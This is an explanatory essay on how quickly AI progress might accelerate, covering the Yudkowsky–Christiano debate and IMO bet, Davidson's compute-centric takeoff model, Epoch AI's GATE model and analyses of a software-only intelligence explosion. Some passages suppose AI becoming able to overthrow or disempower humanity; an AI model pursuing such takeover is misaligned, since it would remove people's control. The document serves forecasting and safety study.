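If progress in Go was surprising because the field was neglected, then heavy investment should prevent such surprises in AI. Christiano expected total investment to reach trillions of dollars, by which time somebody would have tried every obvious improvement. But he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

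Yudkowsky objected that this assumes there are no secrets, so nobody can spend a billion dollars on the right approach before anyone else has spent a hundred million. He argued from history that important inventions often come from just outside the areas that attract the most money. About 15 people built AlphaGo while other companies were putting billions into better software. He added that even financial markets, which have far more participants than AI research, had been slow to react to Covid and the mortgage crisis. He accepted that AGI might come from the middle of a crowded, well-funded field, but thought nobody should assume it would.

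Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that the amount spent on AI would be evidence about who was right. Yudkowsky said that if spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion, an observer should start to suspect that Christiano was right. Christiano guessed that the whole effort, including chips and data centres, would cost around $10 trillion. The industry now spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which is some evidence for Christiano's side. Heavy spending makes it less likely that everyone has overlooked something, but it doesn't rule out a threshold that everyone reaches at about the same time.

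### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it surprisingly hard to identify near-term predictions they disagreed on. Christiano offered to bet on almost any number Yudkowsky chose, including benchmark scores, wages and AI revenue. Yudkowsky expected most trends to hold until near the end and couldn't say which would break, so his short-term forecasts were much like everyone else's. Christiano thought Yudkowsky should therefore stop claiming that events kept surprising gradualists. Christiano also offered a bet on economic growth, giving a 25 percent chance of four consecutive years above 10 percent before 2045, but Yudkowsky could hardly win it before then unless the world was about to end.

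They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold between 2022 and 2025 at 8 percent, against Yudkowsky's 16 percent or more. They staked credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability, so he would gain log₂(16/8), or one bit, if it happened, and Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, if it didn't.

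In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a gold-medal score on that year's IMO problems. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the IMO certified Google's result, while OpenAI had tried the problems without entering. Both companies used general-purpose language models without special tools, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), and prediction markets had put the chance of a gold that year below 50%. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

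The result is better evidence that Christiano's timeline for powerful AI was too long than that its arrival would be abrupt. He had said in advance that losing the bet might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, but that he would move less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problems. Both systems solved five problems and failed the sixth, which was by far the hardest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, so the medals revealed little about progress. Christiano had also warned that few people had invested in automated theorem proving, and he would expect sudden gains in a neglected field anyway.

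### What has happened since

Readers of the debate moved slightly towards Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters on Metaculus gave Christiano's version of slow takeoff a 69 percent chance, about four points less than before the debate. Alexander sided mostly with Christiano. He pointed out that in some laboratories interns do much of the work while a brilliant professor solves the hardest problems, so some levels of ability must be enough for two thirds of AI research but not for all of it.

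AI has since improved through a long series of models, much as Christiano expected. He had predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming a great deal before anything decisive happened. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be surprised if coding models stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano deserves more credit because he predicted what happened, while Yudkowsky had only allowed for it, but Yudkowsky's threshold could still lie ahead.

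Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether models after GPT-3 would need a major new idea to become properly general. Christiano thought larger models and modest changes would be enough. Developers have since made models much larger and trained them by trial and error to reason at length before answering. It is hard to say whether this training counts as a major new idea, because the two never agreed on what would.

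World output has not doubled quickly. This fits Yudkowsky's view, since he expected ordinary growth up to the end, but it is little evidence against Christiano, who gave only a one-in-four chance of four years of very fast growth by 2045. AI research also does not yet run faster without people than with them, and the two men disagreed most about that stage.

Alexander thought that after a long period of gradual progress, anyone who expects a sudden jump soon needs positive evidence for it. Yudkowsky answered that the quantity improving gradually may not be the one that matters. Successive GPT models had stayed close to the existing trend in how well they predicted text, but nobody could have used that trend to work out the score at which they would become useful. Similarly, nobody can yet tell from today's benchmarks what score an AI would need to carry on AI research by itself.

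## Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff driven by compute

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that weaker AI would come before the decisive kind, but neither could calculate how long before. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the first detailed attempt in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He agreed with Christiano that progress would probably be continuous, but his model gave a median takeoff of only three years.

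### From 20 percent of tasks to 100 percent

Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. The model weights each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is anything people could do remotely or with their brains, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts but the manual work doesn't. "Readily" means companies would profit from adapting their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks now.

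The choice of 20 percent is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought AI might reach 5 percent through a single success such as self-driving cars, and that by 50 percent it might already have transformed the economy. Workers receive about half of the world's output of roughly $100 trillion, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth around $10 trillion a year. He thought AI in 2023 could readily automate less than 1 percent of that work.

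Davidson defines takeoff by what AI could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. His takeoff ends at about the point where Bostrom's starts.

### One turn of the loop

Davidson treats the ability of an AI system as a matter of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. For the largest training run at any time,

effective compute = money spent × operations per dollar × software efficiency.

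The loop starts with investment. Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6 percent of tasks. World spending on AI chips would then double about every three years, and the share of those chips used for the largest training run would triple each year until it reached a cap. Spending on research would also grow. From past data, he estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research brings about five doublings in operations per dollar, while each doubling of cumulative spending on software research brings only about 1.25 doublings in efficiency.

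As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks. In Davidson's best-guess version, AI can do 20 percent of tasks with a training run of 10³² operations using 2020 algorithms, and all of them with a run of 10³⁶.

AI that can do more tasks also speeds up research. In Davidson's model, automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies output by 1/(1 − *x*) if AI only keeps pace with the people who have moved to the remaining tasks. With unlimited AI labour, the multiple rises to 1/(1 − *x*)³, the ceiling given earlier for σ = 2/3. Automating 75 percent of research tasks would therefore speed up research 4 to 64 times.

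Faster research brings better chips and software, and automation in the rest of the economy makes the world richer, which provides more money for the next round. Equipment limits the gains at every step. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers with no additional machinery could speed up chip research about 100 times but raise world output only about sixfold. In software research, the limit is compute for experiments.

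### The effective-compute gap

The length of the takeoff depends heavily on how much harder it is to build the AI at the end than the AI at the start. Davidson calls this the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), and defines it as the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, divided by the amount needed for AI that can do 20 percent of them. His best guess was 10,000, though he found anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

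| Evidence | Gap it suggests |
|---|---|
| Even 300 times more compute would not have brought 2023's AI to 20 percent | below 10⁹ |
| GPT-3 took 300 times more compute than GPT-2, and two more such steps might be enough | about 10⁵ |
| People with bigger brains do slightly better on IQ tests | about 10² |
| Automating part of a job can be nearly as hard as automating all of it | smaller |
| AI might have to train on very long tasks to do every job | above 10⁵ |

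The brain-size estimate starts from data in which a 10 percent larger brain goes with about five more IQ points. Davidson extrapolates this, "heroically" in his word, to a gain of about 120 points for a brain ten times larger. An AI model ten times larger might need 100 times more compute to train. This estimate's weakness is that it puts all minds on a single scale. AI can be far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others, so it might do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work long before it could do the rest. Davidson points out that machines may have taken over more than 80 percent of the cognitive work people did in 1700, when most people farmed, without coming close to doing all of it.

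The difficulty of automating only part of a job suggests a lower estimate. Most jobs are set up for one person who knows the whole context, and reorganising them can take decades. An AI that could quickly take over a fifth of such a job might therefore have to be almost good enough to take over all of it. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so 10,000 is a compromise between them and could easily be wrong.

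### Crossing the gap

As a simplified example, suppose the gap is 10,000 and effective compute rises tenfold every two years through human effort alone. Crossing the gap then takes eight years. Davidson also got eight years from a simple calculation without automation. Now suppose that each tenfold rise automates another fifth of all tasks, both in research and elsewhere, and that growth is 1/(1 − *x*) times as fast as it would be without automation, where *x* is the share of tasks AI does. Growth is then 1.25 times as fast when AI does 20 percent of tasks and five times as fast when it does 80 percent.

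| Rise in effective compute since the start | Tasks AI can do | Years at constant growth | Years with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 times | 20% to 40% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10 to 100 times | 40% to 60% | 2 | 1.0 |
| 100 to 1,000 times | 60% to 80% | 2 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 times | 80% to 100% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Whole gap | 20% to 100% | 8 | 3.2 |

Automation makes the crossing 2.5 times as fast, and most of the time saved comes near the end. The last fifth of the tasks takes about ten weeks. In a footnote in the Open Philanthropy edition, Davidson uses the same arithmetic to explain why automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5 in his full simulations.

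The example's ten weeks is shorter than a single large training run takes today, and the example ignores that improvements usually get harder to find. Davidson's full model includes diminishing returns, delays in producing new chips and a penalty for crowding many researchers onto one problem, but it has no delay for the training run. With his best-guess inputs, the takeoff takes about 12 years without automation and about 5 with it. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a website built for the project, where anyone can change those inputs.

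The three-year median comes from 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. It is lower than five years partly because AGI is easy to train in some simulations, so the gap cannot be wide. AI research might also be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case progress would already be accelerating when the takeoff period begins.

Progress in this model is continuous but fast. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, compares it to Mount Everest, where every point is at nearly the same height as the points a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. A slightly worse AI does come first, as Christiano argued in 2018, but this is less reassuring when, in the example, an AI with a tenth of the effective compute comes only ten weeks before the one that can do everything.

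Davidson gave a simpler version of this argument in a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the chips that trained it can afterwards run many copies. He estimated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run it on about 300,000 tasks at once. If a model two generations later were as good as an average OpenAI researcher, the company's research staff would in effect grow from hundreds to tens of millions. Davidson expected AI to become capable of overthrowing humanity less than a year after that. He thought progress could keep accelerating for a while even if the stock of chips stayed fixed, but this is much disputed.

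The simulations also show how late the acceleration becomes obvious. These are the median times for each quantity to double:

| Years before AI could do all cognitive tasks | Operations per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

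In Davidson's median case, world output grows about 80 percent, by rough interpolation, in the four years before its first one-year doubling. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires 100 percent, so this case falls slightly short. Davidson also thought these output figures were too high, because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it.

### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson adjusted the simulated results by hand to reach his own view. He made takeoffs about 30 percent longer to allow for the time it takes to gather data, adopt AI and move workers to new tasks. He also added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting under a year, mostly in case AI improved in a sudden jump. He therefore put the chance of such a takeoff at 25 percent overall, but 15 percent if progress was continuous. All the figures are conditional on AGI arriving by 2100.

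| Takeoff shorter than | All cognitive tasks | AI R&D tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 10% | at most 3% |
| 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

The right-hand column measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of the tasks in AI R&D to when it could readily automate all of them. Takeoff looks slower by this measure because AI research will probably be automated before most other work. When AI can do 20 percent of tasks in the whole economy, it might already do 40 percent of those in AI research, and so be speeding up its own development. Measuring from 20 percent of the whole economy leaves out the slower period before that point.

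The research clock is closer to the stages most forecasters have in mind. Its median of five years is roughly the length of the assisted stage. Davidson then expected less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, unless people deliberately slowed down. His model therefore predicts, from its assumptions about investment, research and the gap, that assisted research lasts years and automated research lasts months. He called his probabilities "massively in flux" and trusted the figure for takeoffs under three months least.

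### How much the model can bear

The model uses a single scale of difficulty. It treats better algorithms as more compute, and more compute always means more tasks done. In reality, some advances let AI do the same tasks with less compute, and others let it do new ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem with merging the two. If research ability were a single quantity, some number of first-year computer science students would be able to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. A model with this flaw will overestimate what millions of copies of a mediocre AI could do.

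Davidson also left out data and training environments (the simulated tasks on which AI practises). If these take years to produce, takeoff could be slower than the model predicts. For work such as laboratory experiments or caring for patients, the data may come only from doing the work in the physical world, and no amount of compute would replace that data.

The model leaves out delays in adopting AI. If companies are slow to use weak AI, it contributes less to research and output, so AGI comes later. But companies might adopt strong AI faster than weak AI, because it needs less supervision and less reorganisation of the work. People outside AI companies would then see little change for years, followed by a great deal at once. Davidson expected short delays inside AI companies, where there are no customers to persuade and fewer regulations. He thought there was about a 15 percent chance that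 AI would become able to disempower humanity before it added even $3 trillion a year to the economy, which is the situation Kokotajlo worries about.

Davidson's measure of takeoff time excludes physical work, but such work still matters because AI that can do every cognitive task still needs people or robots to build chip factories and connect power lines. The model accounts for this by reserving a fixed share of the tasks in each area for machinery, but Davidson had only weak evidence of how tightly machinery limits progress. Economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth base much of their case on such limits.

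Uncertainty about the inputs is probably the largest problem. Alexander says the model has sixteen main inputs and about fifty others. The most important is the compute needed to train AGI, which Davidson took from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors forecast. Cotra estimated it partly by comparing computers with human brains and with evolution, and plausible values span many orders of magnitude. When Davidson lowered the median from about 10³⁶ operations to about 10³¹, the median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median takeoff shrank from 2.9 years to 1.7.

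Alexander also suspects that forecasters adjust their inputs until the date looks sensible, perhaps without noticing. He was less worried about this for takeoff speed, since in 2023 there was no conventional answer to match. He found it easy to shift the date by changing the inputs on the website, but hard to remove the acceleration without choosing values that seemed inconsistent with real economies. The predicted acceleration is therefore better supported than its timing.

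Surprisingly, a slower takeoff can bring AGI sooner in the model. If the compute needed for AGI stays the same, a wider gap means AI becomes useful in research earlier, so it has more time to help build its successors. But this holds only if nothing else changes. The difficulties that keep AI from doing the last few tasks might also make it a poor substitute for people in research, in which case AGI could come later.

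### Epoch AI's model of the whole economy

Davidson assumed how fast spending on AI would grow. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates how much a far-sighted planner would invest to give people as much consumption as possible over time. The planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary equipment, chips and research. It also decides how much compute to use for training better AI and how much for running existing AI.

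The technical paper on *GATE* takes the compute gap from Davidson but makes it wider. At the default settings, AI can do 10 percent of all work at the start of 2025 and all of it after a training run of about 3 × 10³⁶ operations. Automating the remaining 90 percent takes nearly a million times more compute, while the last 80 percent in Davidson's model takes 10,000 times more. Tasks are also slightly harder to substitute for one another than in Davidson's model.

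*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the world economy may grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and by more than 30 percent a year once it can do 50 to 70 percent. The paper then adds three assumptions that slow growth: investors are unsure how much AI will ever automate, developers capture only part of the value of their research, and workers whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to other tasks. Under these assumptions, the economy still grows by 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated, and by more than 30 percent a year around full automation.

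The model fits the present badly, however. It puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output, because its planner knows that AI will eventually do work for which people now earn around $50 trillion a year. Its default settings also predict growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They take the gap between modeled and actual investment as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but it could equally mean that the model is wrong about what investors can expect to earn. For example, the model assumes that AI can replace physical workers without any robots. It also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which makes its predicted growth slower. Epoch AI warns that the results are not its forecasts and that the general patterns are more reliable than the numbers.

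*GATE* supports Davidson's view that AI could change the economy a great deal before it can do everything. It is much less useful for judging whether research would speed up sharply inside AI companies, because it cannot represent a takeoff that happens mostly there. In the model, software can improve by several factors of ten within a year only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as 1,000 percent a year.

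### The 2023 assumptions in 2026

Davidson's assumptions about investment now look too cautious. His best-guess scenario had investors waking up to AI's potential around 2034, which Alexander already thought was too late when he reviewed the report in 2023. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports that the five largest cloud companies made about $380 billion in capital investments in 2025, and gives estimates of $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. Their spending would nearly double in 2026, while Davidson expected world spending on AI chips to take about three years to double even after investors woke up. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since capital investment includes buildings and power supplies. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of American output in early 2026, twice its earlier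 share.

This early spending may have made the fastest takeoffs less likely. Most of Davidson's simulated takeoffs of under a year happened because developers suddenly used far more of the world's existing chips for one training run. In 2023 he thought that share could grow 1,000 to 10,000 times, but that by 2030 there would be room for it to grow only 10 to 100 times. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their combined share can now rise no more than fivefold. A single training run uses only part of one company's chips, so its share can still grow, but by much less than when AI companies were small.

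Software has probably also improved faster than Davidson assumed. He assumed efficiency would double every 2.5 years, although most measurements at the time gave one to two years. *GATE* starts with efficiency growing 70 percent a year, or about one doubling annually. Estimates still differ by as much as a factor of ten, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, so it is unclear how far off he was.

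Davidson's assumption that AI could make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer has held up well, as today's reasoning models show. He estimated that this might cut the training compute needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000 and bring full automation forward by about five years.

Some new evidence on the gap also comes from the evaluation group METR, which measures how long skilled people take to do the software and research tasks that AI completes half the time. That length has been doubling every four to seven months. Such steady progress would be surprising if month-long tasks required 100,000 times as much training compute as short ones. This makes the widest gaps less likely, at least in AI research, though it doesn't show that AI is improving as steadily at nursing or management.

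Rapid progress also makes it more plausible that AGI needs far less compute than 10³⁶ operations. If so, Davidson's model predicts an earlier and faster takeoff. But it is hard to know how far along the takeoff is, because there is still no agreed way to measure the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily do. Alexander wrote in 2023 that a three-year takeoff would worry him less if he were sure that AI couldn't already do 20 percent of jobs.

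## Whether better software alone could drive an intelligence explosion

In Davidson's 2023 model, better chips, better software and more money are all part of the same feedback loop. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if only software, the quickest of these to improve, kept getting better. They imagine that AI has just become able to do every task in AI research, and that the stock of chips then stops growing. If progress still kept accelerating, that would be a software intelligence explosion.

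Nobody expects chip production to stop, so the real feedback loop would be somewhat stronger than one driven by software alone. But the software-only case matters for policy because most proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking chips, and regulators following them could miss an explosion that needed no new chips.

### A toy model

Suppose a company's chips can run a single AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers make AI twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

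If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the company needs 2 papers, then 6, then 18. The doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and 1.1 months. The times shrink so quickly that even an endless series of doublings would fit into eight months.

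Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress speeds up in the second because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does.

### The returns to research

Eth and Davidson express this as *r*, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software here includes new abilities as well as efficiency. An improvement counts as one doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

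If *S* is the level of software and *R* is all the research effort so far, then

*S* is proportional to *R*^*r*.

For *S* to double, *R* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Since that factor is the same every time, the new effort needed for each doubling is also 2^(1/*r*) times the effort needed for the one before. Meanwhile, each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers that the fixed stock of chips can run. The time each doubling takes, compared with the last, is therefore

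2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

At *r* = 1 the effort needed doubles each time and so does the workforce, so every doubling takes equally long. Below 1 the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and above 1 the workforce grows faster. If the first doubling takes a month, the results are:

| *r* | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
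|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 2 months | 4.8 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 days | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times better. The table assumes that ten researchers get as much done in a month as one does in ten months. In practice they would duplicate some of each other's work, which would bring all the rows closer to the one for *r* = 1.

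The one-month starting point is an illustration from Eth and Davidson, who estimate that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months and that millions of AI researchers might cut this to a month or two. But the first AI able to do all the research might need too much computing to achieve that speed. If it needs thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect this limit to end within months or a few years, because AI would keep needing less computing to run.

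Even a fizzle could be fast at first. With *r* = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about 30-fold in ten months. They consider that roughly comparable to a year of present progress from software, chips and spending combined. But the improvement would start from AI that could already do the work of AI researchers.

### Estimating r

Because *r* relates software to research effort regardless of who supplies the effort, it can be estimated from past human research. Researchers usually divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research behind it. Most of Eth and Davidson's figures come from Epoch AI, which measured computer vision research by counting the people who published papers on it. The language-model figure comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), also published by Epoch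 AI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure, 4, is the crudest. It divides the typical algorithm's yearly efficiency gain, 28 percent, by the yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7 percent. The computer vision estimate uses better data, but it still ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The range for language models, the most relevant field, is 1.1 to 3.2.

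Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures by judgement. They first raise them to a range of about 1 to 4, because the data mostly leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training run, each of which might double *r*. They then halve the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year and the AI researchers in this scenario would not. From this they estimate a 30 to 60 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion if society does nothing to prevent it.

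The adjustments matter as much as the data, and there are reasons to distrust both. Chan and colleagues point out that software and computing power grew together, so the estimates may count gains from bigger computers as the work of researchers. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a great deal in large training runs and much less in small ones. Researchers with only small computers might never have noticed how useful it was.

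Most of the estimates track how much computing it takes to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run one. In image recognition, OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. Nobody knows whether the returns to research on training and running efficiency are also similar for the AI systems that would do the research.

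### How far the run could go

Whatever its value today, *r* must eventually fall to zero, because a fixed set of chips can't run infinitely good software. Eth and Davidson doubt that the limit lies just above human ability. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. Training the largest AI models in early 2025 took close to 10²⁶, and training the first fully automated researchers will probably take more. AI training should therefore be able to become at least a hundred times more efficient before it matches human learning, and the brain is unlikely to be the best possible design.

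Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* tries to estimate how far software could surpass the human brain. Davidson asked various people how and by how much this might happen, then had others review their answers. In the comments, he called the resulting estimates especially speculative and agreed that a much wider range would be fair, which would make the most dramatic explosions more likely.

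The limit has little effect on how long the run lasts. Suppose *r* stays at 1.2 until software reaches its limit, and the first doubling takes a month. Software would reach a limit of 100-fold improvement in about five months, 100,000-fold in about eight, and ten-billion-fold in about nine. In practice, *r* would probably decline along the way, so the last part would be slower. But if *r* is comfortably above 1 when AI takes over the research, most of the progress possible on those chips could happen within a year.

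### Not enough chips for experiments

The most serious objection is that AI researchers learn by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If an AI company had a million brilliant researchers but the same data centres, most of the researchers might be stuck waiting for computing time.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, uses an economic formula to see how much this would matter:

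*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is the amount of AI labour, and α is the weight on computing power. ρ measures how easily labour can replace computing power, and is related to the σ used earlier for tasks by σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, the term *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so even unlimited labour can't raise the pace above α^(1/ρ) × *K*.

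With equal weights, and with *K* and the starting pace both set to 1, the formula gives these speed-ups:

| AI labour | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 32 | no cap |

These caps limit the speed of progress, not the total amount. But ideas would keep getting harder to find, so progress would slow once its pace neared the cap. Any negative ρ therefore eventually ends the explosion, and a strongly negative ρ prevents it from starting.

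Epoch AI has argued that ρ might well be strongly negative. Economists have estimated a σ of 0.7 between labour and equipment in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, unlimited labour could speed it up only about sixfold. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself.

Davidson gives several reasons to think that ρ is closer to zero. The economic studies typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of workers to equipment, while an explosion would change it by factors of thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers but not of smarter ones. Eight AI researchers surveyed for another project guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its typical one. Researchers would also get more from the same chips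 if they chose better experiments, caught bugs before a run and stopped unpromising experiments early. Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

Forethought adds that differences within this range hardly matter until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, since the table above already shows a threefold gap when labour has grown 1,000-fold.

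### Whether experiments get cheaper

Davidson's best reply is that the formula should use experiments as an input instead of holding computing power fixed, because researchers need computing power only to run experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind, so both inputs grow during an explosion.

This works only if experiments of a given kind stay useful. As AI improves, researchers might have to test their ideas on ever larger models, and the efficiency gains would go into running larger experiments. Davidson answers that the number of experiments anyone could run at close to full scale fell over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Progress didn't slow during that time, although it should have if such experiments were essential.

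Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of the formula to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their estimates range from labour and computing power being good substitutes to neither being able to replace the other at all. According to Chan and colleagues, the results rule out a software explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The data don't settle whether experiments must grow this way, so they can support either side.

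There is some direct evidence on that assumption, but it is mixed. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which suggests that small experiments can be very informative. But researchers would have underestimated the transformer if they had tested it only on small models. AI researchers might also turn to work that needs fewer chips, such as better ways of prompting models or linking them together, but it is unclear whether such work could sustain progress for long.

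Ho and Whitfill show that a shortage of chips could prevent an explosion even without a hard cap. They set ρ to zero and give computing power two thirds of the weight. Doubling the labour then multiplies total research input by 2^(1/3), a 26 percent increase, which cuts *r* to about a third of its earlier value and, on their figures for AI companies, puts it below 1. The cut would disappear if the computing power needed for experiments fell as fast as the computing power needed to run AI researchers, because both inputs would then double together. Eth and Davidson's halving of *r* is in effect a compromise between a cut to a third and no cut at all.

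Ho and Whitfill therefore want AI companies and researchers to run experiments on research itself. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each discovers. They also suggest testing how far improvements depend on scale, and separating gains due to better data from those due to better algorithms. Such experiments are sensible because the influences on past progress all grew at once, so researchers can't separate their effects using past data. If a company found that its teams did nearly as well with a tenth of the chips, that would be better evidence about the prospects of an explosion than another decade of publication counts.

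### Training time and data

The three months it takes to train a leading model are another obstacle. At *r* = 1.2 in the earlier table, the tenth doubling takes only 11 days, so either the training process or the pace of doubling would have to change well before then.

Eth and Davidson expect training runs to get shorter. If software becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could use part of the gain to train a model three times faster and the rest to give it ten times as much effective compute. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20 months. If each takes 75 percent as long, they would fit into eight months. Efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also improve the models, so *r* has to be far enough above 1 to make up for the loss.

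Davidson tested this with a spreadsheet model in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Retraining made the explosion about three times as long if the first training run took 100 days, and about twice as long if it took 30. With the 100-day run, the explosion lasted more than ten months unless he chose very extreme inputs; with the 30-day run, it lasted more than seven. Progress still accelerated in both cases, but the delay is worth having because it might turn a few months of automated research into most of a year.

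Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the time between generations central. Most models of an explosion use an equation of the form

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*q*,

where *A* is the level of AI and *k* is a constant. If *q* is above 1, which is the same condition as *r* above 1 in Forethought's terms, *A* reaches infinity on a definite date. No one believes that would really happen, but the date marks when something outside the model has to intervene. Ord proves that *A* cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the time between generations rapidly approaches zero. If every generation takes three months, there are only four in a year, however good each one is.

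The explosion could still be harmful. If the four generations improved AI by factors of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, it would be ten billion times better after a year. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, as when d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*. Then *A* might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million in equal periods of time. Whether progress would keep accelerating is therefore a separate question from whether the equations reach infinity, and it matters more to anyone living through the explosion. Ord expects acceleration to end when the time between generations can't shrink any further.

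A shortage of data could also cause a delay. AI companies now improve their models partly with expert-written text and exercises based on human work, but these run out once AI is better than the experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes that AI would have to make better data than any that exists, which would slow the explosion without stopping it. This conclusion seems most plausible for AI research, where a system can try a change and measure the result. An explosion could therefore produce superhuman AI researchers some time before superhuman biologists, who would still need laboratory data.

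### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

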